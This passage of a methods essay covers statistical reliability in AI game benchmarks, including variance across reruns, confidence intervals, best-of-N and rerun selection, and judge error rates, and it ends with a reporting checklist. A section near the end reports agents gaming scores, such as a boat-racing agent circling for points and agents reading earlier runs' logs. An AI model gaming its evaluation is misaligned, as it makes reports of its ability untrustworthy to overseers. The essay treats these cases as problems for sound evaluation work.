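|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, computer use | 31.4 | 30.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, computer use | 30.8 | 30.9 | 1.1 |
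| Qwen3-VL-235B, semantic actions | 30.8 | 30.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, semantic actions | 30.6 | 30.7 | 1.1 |

The larger model ranks above the smaller one with both kinds of controls in the published ranking, but below it in the ten-run averages. Even those averages are too close to show that the smaller model is better.

When two agents have one run each, the difference between their scores varies more than either score does. If both agents' scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the standard deviation of the difference is √(1.1² + 1.1²), or about 1.6 points. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation once the gap is about twice that, or roughly three points. For agents whose scores vary as little as those of the larger Qwen model with semantic actions, a gap of about 1.4 points would be enough.

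With semantic actions, Gemini 3 Flash (41.9%) leads GPT-5.2 (40.6%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (39.3%) and Seed-1.8 (39.0%) by less than the three-point standard for a clear difference, but its lead over Kimi-K2.5 (37.4%) meets it. With computer use, Seed-1.8 (39.8%) is clearly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (36.1%) but not of Claude (38.3%), and the bottom three agents are within 0.6 points of one another. The 22-point gap between the best agent and the novice human is far too large for variation in the agent's play to explain.

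This standard assumes that the other models vary about as much as the two Qwen models, which nobody has tested. The reruns also used the same 34 games, so they don't show whether the ranking would hold on different games. Results were steady on most games and varied more on a few, including Hextris, Cubefield and Wordle.

Success rates varied by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points between reruns. If each of the 170 tasks independently had a 13% chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 2.6 points. The actual variation is smaller because, as with the coding agents, many tasks have the same result in nearly every run.

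### One livestream is one sample

The public Pokémon playthroughs give much less information about reliability than these reruns. Gemini 2.5 Pro's completed run of Pokémon Blue showed that the model could finish the game with that harness and the help it received. On a second attempt, it might have finished in half the time or got stuck partway. The thousands of moves in a playthrough are not independent tests, because each position depends on what happened before.

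Livestreams are also open to selection. A developer can revise the harness partway through a run, as Gemini's did, or leave a stalled run unfinished, and completed games attract more attention than abandoned ones. Running the agent several times with fixed software and a stopping rule chosen in advance would give a success rate, though this can be expensive when a single game takes hundreds of hours.

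### The case for intervals

RL researchers faced the same problem earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argue that comparing single average scores gives a false impression of progress, because a method can appear to win through lucky runs. Most published results on Atari 100k, the two-hour version of the Atari test, came from three or five runs. They trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games, then drew small groups of these runs to see what other researchers might have reported.

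The reported medians were often far from the 100-run result. OTR, a version of the Rainbow agent, had higher published scores than another version called DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. With medians, it took about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement, while the interquartile mean required fewer runs.

Few laboratories can afford 100 training runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval calculated with a stratified bootstrap. With five runs on each of 26 games, a program draws five scores at random from each game's five, allowing repeats, and averages all the drawn scores. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the averages. Drawing separately from each game ensures that every average includes all 26 games.

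An interval calculated from too few runs can be inaccurate. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculated several kinds of 95% interval from ten runs of one agent, and four of them did not contain the average of 250 runs. In that example, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals. In RL, a new run usually means training the agent again, whereas a language model plays each run with the same parameters. Repeated runs of a language model therefore take less compute, but they don't show how a second model trained in the same way would have played.

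Game benchmarks for language models have only partly adopted this advice. Paglieri and colleagues gave standard errors in 2024, and *Legal Is Not Good* gives confidence intervals. Ouyang and colleagues give standard deviations for 4 of their 18 agents and warn against reading much into small gaps among the rest. *lmgame-Bench* used paired tests to confirm that its harness raised scores in all of its six games except Mario. But the scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, most of the *DiG-bench* results and most of those for VideoGameBench come from single runs.

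The organizers of a 2025 contest based on Orak also announced the winners without any measure of uncertainty. In AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement*, every StarCraft II score for the top teams is 0, 0.333 or 1, which suggests each agent played about three matches. The runner-up among the small models got its entire score of 0.100 from a 0.333 in StarCraft II, so one more loss might have reduced its overall score to 0.

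### How selection raises a score

Choosing the best of several runs raises a score even if the agent has not improved. If an agent's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 points above the agent's true average. The best of ten is on average 1.5 points above it, which is more than the gap between first and second place in GameWorld.

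The published Atari scores for an algorithm called CURL came from an evaluation method that picks out maximum scores, while most other papers reported scores from the end of training. CURL appeared to beat another algorithm, DER. But when Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER by CURL's method, DER scored far higher than CURL's published result.

Rerunning only the bad results has a similar effect. For the original announcement of Schema, the developers reran each ARC-AGI-3 game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. Suppose an agent has an equal chance of scoring 60 or 100 on any game, so its true average is 80. If every 60 is rerun once under this rule, half of the reruns will score 100, and the reported average will rise to 90 even though the agent has not improved.

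*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported each model's score on every public game, so readers can calculate how the rule would have affected those results.

| First model, then model for reruns | Games below 80 | First model alone (%) | With the rerun rule (%) | Second model alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, then Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 86.1 | 96.8 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, then at maximum | 3 | 91.8 | 95.7 | 96.7 |

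The rule adds almost 11 points to Opus's score and 4 points to Sol's. But in both cases the second model scored even higher when it played all 25 games, so the original scores of 98.98% and 95.35% did not greatly overstate how well the harness could perform with the stronger models. They would overstate the ability of Opus, or of Sol at the lower setting. The announced scores differ from the recalculated ones, so they probably came from different runs.

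The simplest correction is to report the score from the first attempts, or to run the second model on every game and report its score separately, as the later paper does. Researchers could also treat the whole procedure as one agent. They would then need to fix the rule in advance, test it on new games, and count the actions and cost of both attempts, including the discarded one, which RHAE leaves out.

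Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra with Schema won all 21 public *DiG-bench* games at maximum effort. Over three runs, it averaged 20.3 wins with a standard deviation of 0.6, so only one run was perfect. With the basic harness, it averaged 18.0. Schema's advantage was much larger at medium effort, where the model averaged 19.3 wins with Schema and 8.7 with the basic harness.

A score's label can also make it unclear how the result was selected. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a "Best@1" of 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3. According to Agentpedia, the developers made three runs, which scored 95.0%, 95.2% and 95.5%, so the reported score is the best of three. The selection makes little difference here, because the average is 95.2%. The developers also reported a "Best@3" of 99.97% without explaining whether they had picked the best result for each level, each game or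 each whole run. That figure shows what the agent can do with three attempts and should not be compared with another agent's score from a single run.

Selection also occurs when developers adjust a harness until it works on particular games. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measures this effect as the improvement on the games used for development minus the improvement on other games. If a change adds 20 points on the development games and 5 on the others, the effect is 15 points. In the experiment, a model wrote its own harness, received feedback from five games and could revise it twice. The model could build a harness, but its revisions did not reliably improve it.

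### Checking that the agent made progress

Reading progress from the game's variables avoids the errors that screen recognition and model judges can introduce. Ouyang and colleagues call their method free of noise because the same game state always produces the same score, but a mistake in the scoring program would also produce the same wrong score each time.

The Orak contest's program did not properly clear its counters of Pokémon milestones between episodes, so an agent could have received credit for progress from an earlier attempt. AIcrowd reports that the organizers fixed this and an inconsistent scoring scale before they confirmed the results. The published weights for the four games still add up to only 0.90, so that is the highest possible score.

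Screen recognition is useful when researchers have no access to a game's variables, but it can misread a small digit, miss a message that disappears quickly or fail to match a checkpoint image because the character is standing somewhere else. A model acting as judge can handle more varied scenes, but it can also misread them or base its verdict on an agent's mistaken account of what happened.

Even a low error rate matters when success is rare. Suppose agents complete 2% of tasks and a judge misclassifies 3% of successes and 3% of failures. The measured success rate will be about 4.9%, because most attempts fail and the judge wrongly passes some of them. Few game benchmarks publish an error rate for their judges. Researchers who use screen recognition or a judge should check a sample by hand, as Liu and colleagues did with their annotations, and report separate error rates for successes and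 failures.

### When the agent exploits the score

Reading a score accurately does not help if the score rewards the wrong thing. In 2016, OpenAI described an RL agent it had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players. Measuring progress around the course would have exposed the problem.

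Agents can also find answers outside the game. The British research funding agency ARIA (2026) describes tests in which agents had to discover the rules of a simulated world. When old logs were visible, some agents tried to read about previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments. This is a sensible way to succeed, but it means the runs no longer count as independent repeats. The researchers therefore isolated each run and restricted its memory.

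People also exploit scores. The Orak contest's rules allowed the organizers to disqualify entries with routes or coordinates written for the public test. Under the same rules, an agent scored zero on any game in which it hardly used its language model, since an ordinary program could have been playing instead.

Recordings make some of these problems easier to find. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* saves every run and produces an online scorecard with a replay. Prime Agent's scorecard shows 178 of 183 levels completed in 11,245 actions, but Agentpedia points out that the scorecard does not identify the model or the full harness. A scorecard can confirm which actions someone submitted, but not how the agent chose them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* therefore leaves readers to validate the entries themselves.

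### What a report should state

A reader needs the following information to compare one game score with another:

- The benchmark's version, the exact games and levels, and whether the developers could study them beforehand.
- The model's exact name, its reasoning and temperature settings, and the dates of the runs.
- Everything the agent received at each step, including any privileged state.
- The commands it could use, and how the harness turned them into moves.
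- Whether the game paused, how fast it ran, and how long the agent took to reply.
- The limits on actions, time, tokens and money, and how the researchers scored runs that crashed or reached a limit.
- The full prompt and harness code, including memory, tools and the API settings for retained reasoning and compaction that Bigio and Sanders recommend.
- Any training on the game, guides, notes from earlier runs or human help during play.
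- The scoring formula and its version, the method of checking progress, and the type of average.
- The number of human players, their experience, and the conditions they played under.
- For an RL agent, the amount of practice, the observations and the reward.
- The number of runs per game, the seeds, the result of every run, and an interval for the overall score.
- Any rule for repeating or discarding runs, when the researchers chose it, and the score without it.
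- The total cost and number of actions, including discarded attempts, with logs or replays that other people can check.
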